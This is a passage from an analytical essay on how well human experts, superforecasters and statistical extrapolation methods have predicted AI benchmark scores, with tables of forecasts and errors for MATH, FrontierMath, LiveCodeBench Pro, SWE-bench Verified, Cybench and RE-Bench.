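Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters more than experts. One cause was missing the news about Minerva, a model released around the time the participants gave their first answers. According to Steinhardt, superforecasters at that stage gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50%. The experts' final median was 80%. Knowing about one recent model seems to have mattered more here than general forecasting skill.

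The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025, it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks introduced that June. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

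A reader commented on that report that the problem set had only 15 hard problems, so a forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, three more than forecast. When the panel answered, the four best models had solved one each. Together, the earlier models had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. Percentages on such a small set make both the progress and the error look more precise than they are.

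### Forecasts for the end of 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The questions are about the end of the year, so nobody can fully grade the answers yet, but results from other forecasts for the same date give some indication of the answers' accuracy.

In April and May 2026, the expert panel predicted METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that the best model completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That increase was about 85% of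 the gain that experts expected by December, with more than seven months left in the year.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published her predictions in January in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She expected METR's 50% horizon to rise from just under five hours to 24 hours. She wrote in the same newsletter, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), that by early March this already seemed clearly too conservative.

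Her ECI forecast has held up better. She predicted that the highest value would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year, and GPT-6 Astra was at 167 in September. She then used the index to forecast individual benchmarks, much as in the three-step method. An ECI of 169 implied about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems, which she lowered to 80% because she expected progress to slow near the ceiling.

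### Do the errors run in one direction?

Most of the forecasts above were too low. The next table compares the gain forecasters expected with the actual gain, both in logits. A figure of 50% means they expected half the gain that occurred.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, for June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 26% |
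| FrontierMath, before o3 | 2% | About 10% | 40.7% | About 50% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard | 6.7% | 14% | At least 33% | At most 43% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 73% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 52% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 144% |

On the three benchmarks where models started below 10%, forecasters predicted at most half of the actual gain. These are the closest cases to a hard benchmark on its release day. The borrowed slope made the same kind of error on ARC-AGI-3. Forecasters' errors on their other three benchmarks were smaller, averaging about 13 points compared with 29, and one was positive.

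Other forecasts were too high. Cotra overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark in the 2025 survey except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before OpenAI announced o3. Staff of the AI Futures Project did well on Cybench but predicted too high a score on RE-Bench or SWE-bench Verified. Their group had also published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

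*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public predictions about that year, found that most overestimated AI capabilities. It warns of a selection effect, since people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish predictions. An older analysis of 64 Metaculus questions, summarised in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

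The direction of the error depends a good deal on who is forecasting and what has just happened. Forecasts from generalists and broad expert panels have mostly been too low, while those from people who follow AI closely and expect rapid change have often been too high. On FrontierMath, a single announcement moved the median forecast from 30 points too low to 10 points too high. Raising every forecast to correct the first error would have made the second one worse.

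The choice of benchmarks probably exaggerates forecasters' tendency to predict scores that are too low, because the organisers mostly picked prominent tests that companies had reasons to work on. In the Hypermind contest, the one benchmark where progress fell short of forecasts tested resistance to attacks on image recognition. Developers had less commercial reason to improve on it than on mathematics or general knowledge.

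## Have statistical forecasts beaten human forecasters?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of statistical and human forecasts on newly released benchmarks. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which tested participants' accuracy on 38 questions against that of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either rule. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

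Most of those questions were about other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly and many unlikely events didn't happen. Benchmark scores can change quickly. The best score on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in about a year, so a no-change rule would have missed by 43 points. A new benchmark also has no trend for a rule to extend.

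### Three benchmarks with both kinds of forecast

Statistical and human forecasts can be compared more closely on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts of January 2026 scores on all three, predicting Elo rating from release date and then score from Elo rating. In the AI Digest survey, people had forecast scores on the same benchmarks for the end of 2025. The table uses the starting scores listed when the survey opened and the outcomes Epoch AI reported.

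| Benchmark | Starting score | Statistical forecast | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The next table gives the errors. A plus sign means the forecast was too high.

| Benchmark | Statistical error | Survey error | Statistical error in logits | Survey error in logits |
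|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +6.1 points | +7.1 points | +0.46 | +0.55 |
| Cybench | −16 points | −20 points | −0.85 | −1.03 |
| RE-Bench | −0.40 | −0.03 | – | – |

The statistical forecast was slightly closer on the two percentage benchmarks, but the survey was much closer on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues also give 85% for SWE-bench Verified in one place, which would reduce the error on that benchmark to 4.1 points.

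### Differences in setup and timing

The result depends heavily on which statistical forecasts are compared with the survey. The 87% and 66% forecasts are for highly tuned setups, which is the right comparison because the survey question was about the best score anyone had reached. The forecasts for a simple setup were 54% and 55%, both about 27 points too low. If the paper had published only those, the survey would have been more accurate on all three benchmarks.

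For RE-Bench, the only statistical forecast assumes a simple setup. Pimpale and colleagues based it on METR's scores for eight models and warned that it might be too low because METR had not put much effort into tuning. The survey, however, accepted heavily tuned results. According to Binksmith and colleagues, its starting score came from giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 128 half-hour attempts at each problem and keeping the best. The statistical forecast of 0.73 was only about 0.12 above that starting score. Some of the survey's large advantage on this benchmark therefore comes from the two forecasts having different targets.

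The margins on the other two benchmarks are too small to mean much. Anthropic ran 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, as Ajeya Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence. The four-point gap between the statistical forecast and the survey median equals fewer than two tasks. With only 39 tasks, chance alone gives the outcome a standard error of about six points.

The forecasts were also made at different times. Pimpale and colleagues published theirs several weeks after the survey closed, and some respondents had answered before OpenAI announced o3. For SWE-bench Verified, a human forecast is available from the same month as the paper. Ten people answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) between 9 and 17 February, and their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 94.2%. This was 13 points too high, about twice the error of the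 statistical forecast. The middle half of the combined human forecast ran from 90.5% to 96.9%, well above the actual score.

AI 2027, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published that spring, also forecast too high a score. It predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. Its starting point of 72% seems to be o3's early result, which came from several attempts at each task.

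All of these forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, including the statistical one, and a ceiling below 100% may be part of the reason. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that scores could reach 100%. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, and found that the models it had run solved only 87% of the problems between them. If the real ceiling was 92.5%, the same gain in logits from 62.2%, the best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have led to about 83% instead of 87%. A proper refit would probably give a slightly higher figure, because the slope would change too. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems alone held scores to about 80%.

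### Shared errors and shared methods

The statistical and survey forecasts were wrong in the same direction on all three benchmarks. Averaging them would have helped little on Cybench, where the average of 64% is still 18 points too low. An unexpected factor, such as how much reasoning models improved at hacking tasks, probably affected both. The three benchmarks also draw on related programming skills, so they amount to fewer than three independent tests.

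The survey median also mixes judgment with trend extrapolation. The AI Futures Project explains that it is the median of respondents' individual central forecasts, and some respondents had extrapolated trends. Epoch AI read the reasons people gave for their RE-Bench forecasts. Those who predicted between 0.9 and 1.2, the range that contains both the median and the outcome, tended to rely more on past rates of improvement. Those who predicted higher scores more often argued that companies would optimize for such tasks, or that the tasks suited reasoning models. The survey's best result may therefore owe a good deal to informal trend extrapolation, although respondents extrapolated differently.

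By February 2025, RE-Bench was already about three months old, and SWE-bench Verified and Cybench were about six months old. Pimpale and colleagues had also run 17 models on the two older benchmarks, which gave them far more data than a forecaster has on release day.

They also forecast when scores would reach certain levels. Their central date for a score of 1 on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that level about a year earlier, still within the interval. They calculated their intervals by refitting the method to 10,000 resampled versions of the data, which accounts for noise in past scores but not for a change in how developers build models.

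### What a statistical forecast uses

A statistical forecast relies on scores rising together across benchmarks, and it applies the same rule to each benchmark. It also stays within limits that people sometimes overlook. Epoch AI calculates that the highest possible scores on the seven RE-Bench problems average 1.82, yet some respondents forecast more than that. Epoch AI suspects they hadn't considered the limit. Pimpale and colleagues' curve levels off at 1.67, so it couldn't have produced such a forecast.

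The main weakness of extrapolating from past scores is that they contain little information about why progress happened. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that extending the capability trend leaves out what drives it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, argues that several independent trends, such as those in computing power, benchmark scores and the length of tasks that models complete, can support one another, but that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

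Reasoning models were a breakthrough of this kind. Pimpale and colleagues, whose data mostly predated these models, warned that progress might be faster than forecast. It was faster on Cybench and RE-Bench but not on SWE-bench Verified. The warning was a human judgment that their method could not quantify.

### What a person can add

Human forecasters can use news as soon as it appears. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, survey respondents could raise their forecasts the same day. Pimpale and colleagues' method couldn't include o3 because it requires a model's Elo rating, which comes from public votes, and o3 wasn't yet public when they published in February.

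People can also consider which companies will work on a benchmark. Reasoning about companies' motives led survey respondents to forecast higher scores on SWE-bench Verified and lower scores on Cybench, and both median forecasts were further from the outcome than the statistical forecasts were.

The other advantage is being able to read the test. This has some value, since GPT-5.5 filled gaps in a score matrix more accurately when it saw the real names of models and benchmarks. But reading a description is of limited help. In the small pilot by Park and colleagues, the doctoral students' predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with the actual scores, accounting for about 16% of the variance.

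### Which benchmarks should favour which side?

A statistical forecast should do best on a benchmark that resembles older ones and already has scores well above zero from models of different strengths. It also helps if everyone runs the benchmark the same way. SWE-bench Verified came closest to meeting these conditions in early 2025, although setups varied. The statistical forecast beat the survey there by only a point, and it beat the Metaculus forecasters by more.

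People should do better than statistical forecasts when a benchmark has an unusual format or scoring rule, or when something important has happened that isn't in the scores yet. The survey's win on RE-Bench is unsurprising, since RE-Bench was the youngest of the three benchmarks, had its own scale and had results from only eight models. But the win is weak support because the forecasts had different targets on that benchmark. People might also have done better on ARC-AGI-3, which has an unusual scoring rule, but they would have needed to know much more than the rule to get close. Even after allowing for it, the borrowed-slope forecast for Astra was about 50 points too low.

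A rough calculation suggests that people don't have the advantage even when every score is near zero and gives little information about a benchmark's difficulty. The calculation applies the three borrowed slopes from the ARC-AGI-3 example to two hard benchmarks for which people also made forecasts, the original FrontierMath and the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. For FrontierMath, it starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 2%, at a capability of about 130. For LiveCodeBench Pro, it starts from a score of 6.7%, which is one problem out of 15.

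| Benchmark and assumed rise in capability | Slope 0.08 | Slope 0.166 | Slope 0.21 | Human median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 6.5 points | 3% | 6% | 7% | About 10%, before o3 | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, 24 points | 12% | 52% | 76% | About 50%, after o3 | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 15 points | 19% | 46% | 63% | 14% | At least 33% |

The first row assumes that capability rises 6 points a year, the pace of models that don't reason before answering. Someone who assumed that pace in November 2024 would have forecast even lower scores than the survey respondents did before o3. The second row uses the actual rise, which nobody knew in advance. According to Cotra, the highest ECI was 154 at the end of 2025. With that rise, the middle slope gives a forecast 12 points too high, about as good as the human median after o3, but forecasts across the full range of slopes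 run from 12% to 76%. For FrontierMath, a forecaster needed to anticipate the jump in capability and choose a suitable slope.

The forecasts also depend on the starting score. OpenAI's o1-mini had a higher index value than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scored only 1% on FrontierMath, and starting from that score would have lowered every forecast in the first two rows.

The LiveCodeBench Pro row is a fairer test, because a pace of about 14 points a year was already visible when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in late 2025. All three slopes give a higher forecast than the median expert's 14%. A 15-point rise in capability would give 14% only if the slope were 0.055, which is shallower than even WeirdML's. Nobody can fully grade these forecasts until the end of 2026, but so far even the lowest statistical forecast is closer to GPT-5.2's 33% than the expert median is.

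This is only one benchmark. A score of one out of 15 has a standard error of about one logit, so the middle forecast of 46% could easily have been 24% or 70%. The calculation suggests one reason why people often forecast too low on hard tests. A score of 6.7% looks like near-total failure, and doubling it may feel like a bold forecast, but it is a small step on the logit scale.

Forecasts can also be too high after a benchmark's score has jumped. Epoch AI's overly high expectations for FrontierMath after o3 were based partly on simulations of benchmark progress that used the limited data available. A statistical method can therefore give too much weight to one surprising result, just as people can, especially when few other scores are available.

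Cotra's forecasts for 2026 combined the two approaches. She forecast the best model's ECI herself and relied mostly on the statistical curve to convert that forecast into benchmark scores. For FrontierMath's hardest tier and any other benchmark in the index that was far from saturation, she accepted whatever score the curve gave. She could do this only for benchmarks already in the index, which had enough results for Epoch AI to estimate their difficulty and slope.
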